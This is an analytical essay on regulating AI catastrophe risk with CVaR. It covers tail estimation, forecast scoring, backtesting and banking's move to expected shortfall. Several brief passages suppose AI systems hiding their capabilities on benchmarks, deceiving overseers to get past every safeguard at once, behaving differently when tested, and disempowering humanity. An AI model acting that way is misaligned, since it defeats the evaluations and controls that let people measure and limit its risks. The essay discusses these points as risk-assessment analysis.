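Mogensen argues that no known principle both respects people's attitudes and gives acceptable results when the population varies. A person's risk-weighted welfare is arguably undefined if they might never exist. One repair is to calculate it separately for each possible population and combine the results, again giving more weight to the worse ones. In Mogensen's example with three equally likely cases, this gives a score of about 6.7. Adding only one more person, with a life worth living, to one of the cases lowers the score to about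 4.6. The extra person makes two of the populations identical, so the rule merges those cases and penalises the uncertainty within them twice.

These objections weaken the claim that morality requires everyone to be risk-averse. But a regulator who has already decided to minimise CVaR for some other reason still faces the reversal in the first table, because it depends only on the regulator's attitude to risk.

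### Reducing the risk of misery directly

More practically, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that someone who fears a miserable future can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, shifting probability from misery to a happy or middling future is better than shifting the same amount to extinction.

CVaR doesn't reflect even this. In the first table, moving half a percentage point of probability from misery to happiness would lower CVaR at a 1% tail fraction from 100 to 50, and so would halving the chance of survival. Yet the first change leaves a 50.5% chance of a happy future, and the second leaves 25%.

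Trying to hasten extinction could also make misery more likely. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, concedes that it would need everyone to comply. The realistic methods would be violent or reckless, and could fail in terrible ways. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention advanced AI, which might disempower humanity without killing everyone. Pettigrew assumes that his Quiet End Foundation is painless, so this reply doesn't refute his calculation, but it is a good reason not to act on it.

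They also describe a stranger consequence of his rule. Two planets share a 30% chance of dystopia, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance of utopia, worth 100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. Humanity, on the first planet, can die out now or wait for technology that has a 50% chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the second planet too. With r(p) = p², the gamble on the second planet is worth −2 if humanity dies out now and −15.5 if it waits, because the added chance of an outcome worth 0 takes more weight from utopia than from dystopia. So a rule that rejects the gamble also discourages people from waiting for a chance to stop it. CVaR with a 50% tail fraction also ranks dying out now (−20) above waiting (−30).

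In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson examines arguments that risk aversion fades away over many decisions because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. The paper shows that these arguments fail in several types of case, including decisions with particularly high stakes. Decisions about extinction are one example.

### Different kinds of risk aversion

Whether risk aversion favours preventing extinction also depends on what people want to avoid. Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, published by Rethink Priorities in 2023, compares charitable projects under several kinds of risk aversion. One gives extra weight to the worst states of the world, as Buchak's theory does. Another gives extra weight to the possibility that a donation achieves nothing or does harm. A third is aversion to ambiguous probabilities.

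The scores below are orders of magnitude per $1,000, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. Units differ between columns, so the scores are best compared within a column.

| Project | Risk-neutral | Averse to making no difference | Averse to the worst states | Averse to the worst states and to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, risky, effects last 10,000–100,000 years | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
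| Existential risk, conservative, same duration | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Existential risk, risky, effects last 100–1,000 years | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Existential risk, conservative, same duration | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Aversion to making no difference gives all four existential-risk projects a negative value, even though the conservative ones are more likely to have an effect and less likely to backfire. A donor with this aversion wouldn't fund any of them if they needed at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people to give up saving 10 for certain. A risk-neutral donor would accept a 1% chance. This aversion seems inappropriate for a regulator, since the public cares whether a catastrophe happens, not whether the regulator can take credit for preventing it.

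Aversion to the worst states alone leaves all four projects positive in Duffy's model. This does not necessarily conflict with Pettigrew's result, because the model's worst states combine animal suffering with an existential catastrophe that destroys the value of the future. Duffy leaves futures full of suffering to later work. If the model included them, preventing extinction could make the worst state more likely, as it does in Pettigrew's example.

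### Cutting off the scale at extinction

A regulator could avoid the reversal by giving every outcome worse than extinction the same loss as extinction. All three rows of the first table would then have the same CVaR, because extinction and misery together would fill the tail. The rule would no longer favour extinction, but it would discourage extinction only if the combined chance of extinction and misery were below α.

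The cut-off also prevents remote possibilities of enormous suffering from dominating the calculation. In Pettigrew's example, a future with a probability of 1 in 10 million determines the result, and nobody can estimate a probability that small with confidence.

The cut-off treats a painless extinction and a billion years of agony as equally bad, which few people would accept. Suppose one plan has a 0.3% chance of extinction, another has a 0.2% chance of a long miserable future, and both otherwise lead to a long happy one. Pettigrew's values make the miserable future twice as great a loss as extinction, measured from the happy future. With α at 1%, CVaR without the cut-off is 0.3 times the loss from extinction for the first plan and 0.4 times for the second. With the cut-off, the second plan's CVaR falls to 0.2 times that loss, so the regulator would choose the plan that risks the miserable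 future.

Separate probability caps on extinction and on worse outcomes would avoid this. The regulator could make the cap on misery much stricter, and the cap on extinction would still stop anyone from reducing the chance of misery by raising the chance of extinction above its limit. People who think misery is vastly worse than extinction may object that some of these trades are worth making, but they would have to argue openly for a higher cap on extinction.

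## Estimating the tail and checking the estimates

To apply a limit on catastrophe, whether it caps a probability or a CVaR, an analyst has to estimate how likely rare disasters are and how much harm they would do. Banks can estimate their losses from years of daily prices and check those estimates against the results of each new trading day. No AI system has killed a million people, so an analyst has to build the loss distribution from scenarios and judgment, with very little to test it against.

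### Six steps from an attack to a damage estimate

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method and applies it to cyberattacks that use language models.

1. Choose scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Standard lists of these give 560 combinations, which the analysts cut to a representative few by considering past attacks, plausibility and what language models are good at.
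2. Break each scenario into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The chance of success depends in turn on the separate steps of the attack.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from historical rates, incident reports and expert advice.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do. These are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
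5. Ask experts how the quantities would change if attackers had a model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. The experts make estimates alone, discuss them and then revise them.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values at random from the experts' ranges and works out the damage each time.

An invented example shows how the quantities multiply. Suppose 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, and each attempt has four steps, with chances of success of 50%, 40%, 30% and 50%. Then 3% of attempts succeed. If each successful attempt does $10 million of damage, the expected damage is $30 million a year. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the four chances to 60%, 60%, 50% and 60%, the expected damage would be $216 million a year. That is about seven times as much, although no single step became more than 1.7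 times as likely to succeed.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method in nine detailed models. It takes the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a framework that classifies attackers' tactics and techniques.

Murray and colleagues also tried to check the experts they consulted. They gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that a reviewer can catch gross errors in a familiar field, but it doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right. Human experts may also need up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model, so the team tried having a language model play five cybersecurity specialists. Its estimates closely matched those of one of two human groups.

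The main difficulty for CVaR is that each draw of the simulation picks a value for every probability and quantity, then calculates only the average damage those values imply. The spread of the results therefore shows how unsure the experts are about the average, not how much damage might happen in a bad year. Suppose all the experts agree that there is a 0.5% chance each year of an attack that does $100 billion of damage, and no damage otherwise. Every draw then gives an average of $500 million, so the CVaR of the simulated averages is $500 million at any tail fraction. The CVaR of the actual damage at a 1% tail fraction is $50 billion, 100 times as much.

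Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total risk when tails are fat, and recommend modelling tail risks separately. They also make no allowance for routes to harm that nobody modelled, and their choice of scenarios favours familiar kinds of attack. If AI systems underperformed on the benchmarks, whether because testers didn't try hard enough or because the systems hid what they could do, the estimates from all the risk models would be too low.

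### Imagined disasters and underwriters

Nobody can assign a probability to a disaster that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to think of more of them, based on an American government exercise for insurers that cover terrorism. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. Each insurer has to estimate its losses, even though no such attack had ever happened.

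In the version for AI, an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who price insurance, estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do. The group also keeps updating its estimates for disasters that have happened. The agency combines the figures, publishes them with the story, and then writes another story. In one of the paper's stories, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and then exposes 5,000 riders on the New York subway to it.

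The gain from doing this is simple to express. If a kind of disaster strikes λ times a year on average and does an average damage of ξ, its expected yearly damage is λξ. An analyst who doesn't go looking for such disasters, and notices this one only with probability π, underestimates the damage by

$$(1-\pi)\,\lambda\,\xi$$

on average. For a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a million deaths, λξ is 1,000 deaths. If π is 30%, the analyst misses 700 of them.

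Separating the writers from the underwriters seems wise, because the underwriters can then give a frightening story a very low probability. This won't help if they are as frightened as the writers. Details such as an exact date and place make a story useful, but they also make it less likely to come true as written, so a regulator needs the probability of the whole class of similar events. Murray and colleagues face the same problem when they relate a scenario to the broader category it represents.

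The underwriters' answers could go into a table of losses and probabilities, from which anyone can calculate CVaR. But Carpenter and colleagues admit that imagined losses aren't checked against real ones. They model the errors as cancelling out on average, which would leave the estimate of expected loss unbiased. However, underwriters who shared a mistaken belief about AI would all err in the same direction, and further rounds wouldn't correct the error. The estimate also leaves out disasters that nobody imagines. A misaligned AI system might favour harms that people had not prepared for, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some of the stories private.

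### A case with plenty of data

Estimating CVaR is much easier when the harm is small and repeatable. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (*SHARP*, 2026) gave eleven language models the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three AI judges rated each reply for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, and a formula combined the ratings into one harm score. With a tail fraction of 5%, CVaR is the average score on roughly the worst 45 prompts.

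| Model | Average score | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro has a slightly worse average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but a better tail, which an ordinary benchmark score would not show. Some models' scores are too close to separate statistically, and a low score may mean only that a model refused to answer.

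The study also gives a real example of a change of scale reversing a CVaR comparison. The combined score runs from 0 to 1, and most models' worst replies score close to 1, so Abhishek and colleagues prefer a logarithmic version that spreads those scores out. Both versions rank individual replies in the same order, but Qwen3-235B has a lower CVaR than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original scale (0.967 against 0.971) and a higher one on the logarithmic scale (3.895 against 3.868).

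Abhishek and colleagues say their scores are not calibrated estimates of real-world harm. The exercise works because anyone who doubts a figure can rerun the prompts.

### How much the shape of the tail matters

Records of real disasters usually run out well before the worst cases, so analysts fit a curve to the events they have and extend it. A common choice is the Pareto distribution, in which

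$$P(L>x)=\left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{a}\quad\text{for } x\ge m.$$

Here m is the smallest loss the curve covers and a is the tail index, which is lower for heavier tails. VaR at tail fraction u is m·u^(−1/a), and averaging this over all u up to α gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha m\,u^{-1/a}\,du=\frac{a}{a-1}\,\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)\quad\text{for } a>1.$$

When a is 1 or less, the integral is infinite. In the next table, VaR at a 1% tail fraction is a million deaths in every row. The third column caps losses at 8 billion deaths, and the last gives the chance that losses reach that cap.

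| Tail index a | CVaR without an upper limit | CVaR with a limit of 8 billion | Implied chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | 1 in 51 trillion |
| 2 | 2 million | 2 million | 1 in 6.4 billion |
| 1.1 | 11 million | 6.9 million | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 | infinite | 10 million | 1 in 800,000 |
| 0.5 | infinite | 178 million | 1 in 8,900 |

A regulator who knew only the VaR could not tell these rows apart, and there may be too few past disasters to show which row is right. The usual estimate of a from k extreme events has a standard error of about a/√k. With 25 events and an estimate of 1.3, the 95% range for a runs from about 0.8 to 1.8, so CVaR could be anywhere from just over twice the VaR to infinite. Narrowing the range to between 1.2 and 1.4 would take nearly 700 events, and CVaR could still be anywhere from 3.5 to 6 times the VaR.

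Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed how a shortage of data can itself produce a heavy tail. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, but people must estimate its spread from a limited number of observations. Because the spread may be larger than it looks, their predictions should have much fatter tails than a normal distribution. With a standard utility function, under which utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected benefit of setting aside a little more for the future is then infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

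The theorem assumes that losses have no upper limit. If losses are measured in deaths, a finite population sets a limit, but with a heavy tail CVaR depends greatly on where that limit is. The limit in turn depends on whether future generations count, which is an old dispute. If extinction counted as 10¹⁶ lives and the curve continued up to that figure, CVaR in the last row would rise from 178 million to about 200 billion, while in the first row it would stay at 1.5 million.

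Extending a curve also assumes that extinction is a very large version of the disasters in the record. This may be reasonable for pandemics. But an AI takeover could happen differently from anything that caused the smaller death tolls, in which case the curve contains no information about it. A separate 0.1% chance of extinction would add about 800 million deaths to CVaR in every row, far more than the entire CVaR estimated from the curve.

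*Dark Speculation* leaves some of these cases out. It assumes that losses have a finite average and a moment-generating function, which in practice requires the chance of a loss to fall at least exponentially as the loss grows. A Pareto tail falls more slowly than exponentially, even when its average is finite.

### Scoring forecasts of the tail

A regulator who wants to know whose forecasts are best can use a scoring rule, which gives each forecaster a penalty that depends on the forecast and on what happens. Statisticians call a statistic elicitable if some scoring rule gives the truthful figure a lower expected penalty than any other. The expected loss is elicitable because squared error is such a rule.

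VaR is elicitable too, provided that only one loss level fits the chosen tail fraction. If a forecaster reports x and the loss turns out to be L, the penalty can be

$$x+\frac{(L-x)_+}{\alpha}.$$

The expected penalty is the expression in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. It is lowest when x is the VaR, and its lowest value is the CVaR.

Tilmann Gneiting showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) that no scoring rule for CVaR alone guarantees the best expected score to the true value and only the true value. Comparing three risks at α = 50% shows why.

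| Risk | Worst half of cases | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| A: a certain loss of 1 | 1 throughout | 1 |
| B: a 25% chance of losing 2, otherwise 0 | half 2, half 0 | 1 |
| A coin toss between A and B | a quarter 2, three quarters 1 | 1.25 |

Suppose a scoring rule for CVaR existed. A forecaster who faced either A or B would then minimise the expected penalty by reporting 1. The expected penalty under the coin toss is the average of the expected penalties under A and B, so reporting 1 would minimise that too. The forecaster would therefore report 1 for the coin toss, but the correct answer is 1.25.

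The three risks do have different VaRs: 1 for A and for the coin toss, and 0 for B. Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel (2016) proved, in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle*, that a rule can score VaR and CVaR together. If a forecaster reports v for VaR and a positive number e for CVaR, one such penalty is

$$\frac{1}{e}\left(v+\frac{(L-v)_+}{\alpha}\right)+\ln e.$$

For any e, the expected value of the bracket is lowest when v is the true VaR, and that lowest value is the true CVaR, C. The expected score is then C/e + ln e, which is lowest when e = C. So forecasting the true VaR and CVaR gives the best expected score, and a regulator could rank CVaR forecasters by also requiring them to forecast VaR.

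This makes Gneiting's result less of a problem for using CVaR than it first seemed. The result also gives VaR little advantage in the case of extinction. If extinction is the only possible harm, a forecaster who puts its chance at 0.9% and one who puts it at one in a billion would both truthfully report a VaR of zero at a 1% tail fraction, so a scoring rule for VaR would reward both for the same report.

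### Backtests

Banks check whether a model is good enough, rather than just better than others, by comparing its past forecasts with what happened afterwards, which they call backtesting. Under the Basel rules, the international standards for bank supervision, a bank counts the days on which its loss exceeded its forecast of VaR at a 1% tail fraction. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 such exceptions in 250 trading days. Up to four put the bank in a green zone, five to nine in a yellow zone where it may have to hold more capital, and ten or more in a red zone.

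Even with 250 results, the test is rough. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of leaving the green zone by chance alone, and a model whose true exception rate is twice what it should be has a 44% chance of staying in it. The count also doesn't reflect how large the exceptions are.

Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely (2014), in *Back-Testing Expected Shortfall*, argued that elicitability matters for comparing models but not for testing one. They proposed three tests of CVaR. One of them, written here for losses over T days, uses the ratio

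$$R=\frac{1}{T\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{L_t\,\mathbf{1}_{\{L_t>\mathrm{VaR}_t\}}}{\mathrm{CVaR}_t}.$$

If the forecasts are right and losses vary smoothly, R should be about 1. Suppose α is 2.5% and T is 250, so Tα is 6.25, and the bank has six exceptions, each three times its forecast CVaR. Counting exceptions would not reveal a problem, because six is about the expected number. But R is 18/6.25, or 2.88. Acerbi and Székely found that for a wide range of tails, R would exceed about 1.7 only about 5% of the time if the model were accurate, so this model fails the test.

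A method for checking CVaR therefore exists, but it requires a few hundred outcomes, including several from the tail. A bank gets that many in a year, but collecting them for a risk measured once a year would take 250 years.

### Why extinction forecasts escape the checks

If the chance of a disaster were 1% in each trial, the chance of 299 trials without one would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. It therefore takes 299 clean trials to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), which proposes a procedure for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, lists the numbers for the first three rows below. The fourth row applies the same formula to the chance of extinction that the earlier CVaR limit of a million deaths permits.

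| Risk per trial to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1.25 in a million | 2.4 million |

The trials also have to be independent and resemble actual use. If each trial is a year of operating advanced AI, nobody can collect 299 of them, and the systems would change radically long before the last trial.

Waiting would do little to settle the existing disagreements either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If no such catastrophe happens by then, someone who began with equal confidence in the two groups should be only about 56% confident in the sceptics.

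Extinction raises a further problem that waiting longer can't solve. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance at 0.01% and another at 0.9%. At a 1% tail fraction, their CVaRs are 80 million and 7.2 billion deaths, and both have a VaR of zero. Under the joint penalty above, in a year without deaths the first forecaster's penalty is ln(80 million), about 18.2, and the second's is ln(7.2 billion), about 22.7. The first therefore scores better in every year that anyone survives to read the scores. The rule rewards honesty only because the higher forecast scores so much better when the disaster happens, and after extinction no one is left to receive that reward. A forecaster who cared about reputation or pay would do best to report the lowest figure that people would believe.

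After a recoverable catastrophe, by contrast, survivors could compare the forecasts. If a pandemic killed a million people, those who had warned of it would get the credit.

### Precursors, near misses and rare behaviours

Analysts can't safely observe a catastrophe, so they look for evidence about the steps that lead to it. When something goes wrong at a reactor, for example, American nuclear regulators calculate how likely the incident was to end in core damage. This lets them learn from hundreds of minor failures without waiting for a meltdown.

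Suppose an AI system could cause a disaster only if four safeguards failed in the same incident. A tester who ran 29 clean trials of each could put each failure rate below 10%. If the failures were independent, the chance of all four failing would be below 1 in 10,000, and the 116 trials would support a bound that would take about 30,000 trials to establish directly. (The confidence that all four bounds hold is lower than the confidence in each one, at about 81%.) But without evidence of independence, the bound for all four failing is 10%, the same as for one. Srivastava recommends this kind of bound for controls that may fail together. It seems especially appropriate here, because an AI system that learned to deceive its overseers might get past every safeguard in the same way.

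Forecasters can check their estimates against near misses and smaller incidents. Murray and colleagues consider AI incident reports too scarce for reliable statistics, but they suggest other tests. Analysts could publish predictions before a study that measures how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. They could also compare their models with security firms' attack records. One of the team's models predicts a substantial rise in double-extortion ransomware attacks per attacker once AI systems can solve nearly all of a certain benchmark. (In double extortion, criminals lock a victim's files and also threaten to publish them.) Security firms should be able to detect a rise that large.

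A failed prediction of this kind would be useful evidence that a model is wrong. A successful one would support the model's estimates for ransomware, though it is hard to tell what caused the rise when AI capabilities and attack rates are both changing quickly. It would give less support to the model's estimates for extinction, because extinction depends on steps that have never occurred.

Rare behaviour by AI models is easier to study because testers can generate as many outputs as their computing budget allows. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes an efficient way to estimate the probability that a model produces a harmful output. Efficiency matters because a test with 10,000 prompts will almost certainly miss a harmful reply that has a one in 10 million chance of occurring, but a service that answers a billion prompts a day will produce about 100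 such replies in that time.

One general technique for such problems is importance sampling, in which testers take outputs from an altered version of the model that misbehaves often, and weight each by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. Testers can also measure how much worse the worst result gets as they add test prompts, and extend the trend to the number of prompts expected in use. With either method, they can get good estimates of a behaviour's frequency without waiting for it to appear. Neither method measures how often the behaviour would lead to a catastrophe, and the estimates may not hold in use if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

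Monitoring after release could fill part of this gap. *CENTRY* compares an AI system's actual behaviour with predictions of it, and uses the differences to infer hidden levels of risk in its data, hardware and models. This might detect a system that is becoming more dangerous. But the framework can't directly measure the probabilities of harmful outcomes or the size of the losses, so a regulator would still need another source for both to calculate a CVaR.

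These methods all replace one large guess with several smaller quantities, some of which people can measure. This is an improvement, and it may show that a plan is more dangerous than its developer claimed. Showing with them that the chance of extinction is below one in a million is much harder, because one unmeasured step or shared weakness can dominate the estimate.

### Reporting a tail figure only when the evidence supports one

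Srivastava proposes that evaluators report VaR or expected shortfall only where a defensible loss distribution exists. Where none exists, they should report bounds and the loss under a severe but plausible scenario, list the scenario's assumptions, and assign it no probability. R-BED defines expected shortfall as the mean of losses at or above VaR, the simple formula that fails when losses take discrete values.

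Under this rule, a developer could report a CVaR for something like the 901 prompts, and perhaps for ordinary ransomware. For extinction, it would have to say that it has no figure. This keeps readers from mistaking an invented number for a measurement. It also removes an incentive to understate small probabilities, because the developer cannot enter zero without explanation and must record either an upper bound or a statement that none is available.

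R-BED forbids ordinary deployment while a claim connected with a very serious consequence remains unresolved. It allows restricted use only if a safeguard outside the model blocks the route to harm and tests have shown that the safeguard works. When the possible consequence is extinction, this could amount to a ban on any system whose developer can't demonstrate such a safeguard. Srivastava says nobody has yet tested whether the new parts of the procedure improve decisions.

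Someone must also decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. A developer who thinks extinction is too far-fetched could leave it out and deploy the system, while another developer with the same system and evidence who thinks it is plausible would have to include it and could not deploy until the claim was resolved.

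## Banking regulation's move from value-at-risk to expected shortfall

From 1996, supervisors based capital rules for trading on VaR. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, they chose expected shortfall, or CVaR, instead. This change is a precedent for replacing a probability cap on AI catastrophe with CVaR, but a limited one, because supervisors changed several other things at the same time and bank losses differ from extinction in important ways.

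### The 1996 rule and the crisis

In January 1996 the Basel Committee required banks to hold capital against losses on their trading books, which are the bonds, shares, currencies and other instruments they hold for short-term profit. Central banks and supervisors agree on standards in the committee, and each country then writes them into its own law. Capital is roughly the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, who bear losses before depositors do.

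Banks with approved models could calculate their own capital requirement. They calculated VaR over ten trading days at a 1% tail fraction, averaged it over the previous 60 days and multiplied the average by at least 3. A bank with an average VaR of $100 million therefore needed at least $300 million of capital.

Banks could meet the rule with a model that used only one year of data, so the model showed little risk after a calm period. VaR could also leave out large losses that seemed unlikely. The Swiss bank UBS lost nearly $19 billion on American mortgages in 2007. It had bought protection against only the first few per cent of losses on many of its highest-rated mortgage securities, and its risk systems then treated those positions as fully hedged.

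In July 2009 the Basel Committee introduced a change that its publication *The market risk framework in brief* (2019) calls a stop-gap. Banks had to calculate a second VaR for their current positions, based on a year of severe stress such as 2007–08, and hold capital for both VaRs. If the stressed VaR was $250 million, the bank in the example needed 3 × ($100 million + $250 million), or $1.05 billion. Its requirement more than tripled, although the rules still measured risk with VaR.

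### Why the Committee chose expected shortfall

The Committee began a fundamental review of the trading-book rules in 2012, published a new standard in January 2016 and revised it in January 2019. In its summary, the Committee says that expected shortfall "makes up for VaR’s shortcomings in capturing the risk of extreme losses".

The same summary lists other faults in the old rules. The rules took too little account of how hard some positions are to sell, and allowed "unrestrained diversification benefits". Supervisors approved models for a whole bank at once, which made it hard to refuse approval for a single trading desk (a team that trades one kind of instrument). The Basel Committee estimated that the 2019 rules would raise capital requirements for market risk by 22% on average compared with the 2009 stop-gap. That figure covers the whole package, so it doesn't isolate the effect of expected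 shortfall.

The contribution was probably small for ordinary trading losses. The Committee moved from a 1% tail fraction to 2.5%, and for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ the two measures nearly coincide:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_{1\%}=2.33\,\sigma,\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_{2.5\%}=\frac{n(1.96)}{0.025}\,\sigma=2.34\,\sigma.$$

Here 1.96 is the cut-off for the worst 2.5% of cases, and n(1.96), about 0.0584, is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. The two measures differ noticeably only when the tail is heavier than the normal curve's. For a Pareto tail with index a, the earlier formulas give an expected shortfall of a/(a − 1) × 0.4^(1/a) times the old VaR.

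| Losses | Expected shortfall at 2.5% divided by VaR at 1% |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1.005 |
| Pareto, a = 5 | 1.04 |
| Pareto, a = 3 | 1.11 |
| Pareto, a = 2 | 1.26 |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 1.63 |
| Normal, plus a 0.9% chance of an extra loss of 10 standard deviations | 1.68 |

Daníelsson and colleagues put the tail index of most financial assets between 3 and 5, a range in which switching from VaR to expected shortfall raises measured risk by only 4% to 11%. The switch matters much more for the asset in the last row, which usually moves little but occasionally collapses. For a plan with a 0.9% chance of extinction and no other harm, the ratio of expected shortfall to VaR is infinite, because VaR is zero.

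The Committee kept VaR for default risk, the trading risk that most resembles extinction. When a bond issuer defaults, the bank's loss jumps from zero to a large amount. Banks that model this risk calculate VaR over one year at a 0.1% tail fraction. If a bank held a single bond with a 0.05% chance of default, that VaR would be zero, however much the bank stood to lose.

### How the current calculation works

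Under the Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019), banks that use their own models calculate a daily figure for the average ten-day loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, then adjust it in several ways.

One adjustment allows for the time a bank needs to sell or hedge a position in a crisis. The standard assigns every risk factor (an interest rate, share price or other market variable) a liquidity horizon of 10, 20, 40, 60 or 120 days. Shares in large companies get 10 days, and the riskier corporate bonds get 60. The adjusted figure is

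$$\mathrm{ES}=\sqrt{\sum_j\left(\mathrm{ES}_j\sqrt{\frac{h_j-h_{j-1}}{10}}\right)^2},$$

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the horizons in days, h₀ is zero, and ESⱼ is the ten-day expected shortfall when only factors with a horizon of at least hⱼ move. Suppose all factors together give $100 million, those with horizons of 20 days or more give $60 million, and those with 40 days give $30 million. With no longer horizons, the adjusted figure is √(100² + 60² + 2 × 30²), or about $124 million.

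The bank then adjusts this figure to reflect a period of stress. Many risk factors have no price record going back to the financial crisis, so the bank uses a reduced set of factors that do, and searches back to at least 2007 for the worst twelve months for its present portfolio. If the expected shortfall from the reduced set is $250 million for those months and $100 million today, the bank multiplies its $124 million by 2.5 to get $310 million.

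The bank can also count only part of the benefit of diversification. It calculates separate figures for interest rates, credit spreads, shares, currencies and commodities, adds them up as if the worst cases all happened at once, and averages this sum with the combined figure. If the sum is $450 million and the combined figure is $310 million, the average is $380 million. The standard then requires the bank to multiply by at least 1.5, so if the $380 million figure stayed the same for 60 days, the bank would need at least $570 million in capital.

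Some risk factors have too few prices to model. To include a factor in its expected shortfall calculation, a bank must usually show 100 real prices from the past year, or 24 if every 90-day period has at least four. For each factor that fails, the bank holds separate capital based on a stress scenario at least as severe as the expected shortfall calculation. If it can't produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss.

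### Where adoption stands in late 2026

The Committee meant the 2019 standard to take effect in January 2022. Nearly five years later, the largest jurisdictions were still changing it or putting it off.

US regulators issued a new proposal on 19 March 2026. It would loosen some limits on banks' own models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«بنك إنجلترا» يقترح تخفيف قواعد «بازل 3» الرأسمالية لدفاتر التداول*, which cites Reuters. Isda, the industry's trade body, estimated that the proposal would cut the "capital hit" from the internal models approach (IMA) of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB) by 59% (Bautzer, 2026, *US regulators cut FRTB’s IMA capital hit by 59%, Isda finds*). The proposal had no deadline, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, thought this would make it hard for banks' risk teams to get resources to prepare.

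The American rules were still not final in November, when the Federal Reserve asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over alleged secret meetings between its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, and bank chiefs. The Fed argued that the suit was premature because the rules were pending, according to Perera's *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature* (2026). On 1 December Bowman testified that the Fed expected to finish the rules shortly, but she gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

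The European Union postponed Basel III's market-risk rules by two years but applied the rest of the package from January 2025. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted temporary changes to these rules for three years from January 2027, including a multiplier to offset increases in capital requirements. Avcioglu (2026) explains in *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years* that the changes would apply unless the European Parliament or the Council objected. Wilkes (2026) reports in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission also intended to start work on permanent changes later that year.

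The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) planned to apply its internal-model rules from 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of its Basel rules. It proposed letting banks model more risks for which trading data is limited. It also wanted to monitor the test that compares a model's daily profits and losses with the trading desk's real ones for three years, instead of one, before the results could affect capital.

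### Banks' own models or standard formulas

A bank can avoid calculating expected shortfall by using the standardised approach. The bank reports how much it would lose if each price moved by a small amount, and the regulator prescribes how large a move to assume and how to combine the losses. For example, if a bank would lose $1 million for each 1% fall in a group of shares and the prescribed fall is 30%, the loss is $30 million. The PRA says this approach is simpler but typically results in higher capital requirements.

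Banks nonetheless seem to prefer the standardised approach. UBS and the Canadian bank BMO, which are already under the new rules, both chose it, according to *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026). *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that by October, Europe's temporary relief had done little to encourage internal models. The title of a November article, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (2026), suggests that further reform won't change this much. India's final rules, which start in April 2027, prescribe a simplified standard formula, according to *RBI issues final guidelines on banks’ capital needs to cover market risks* (The New Indian Express).

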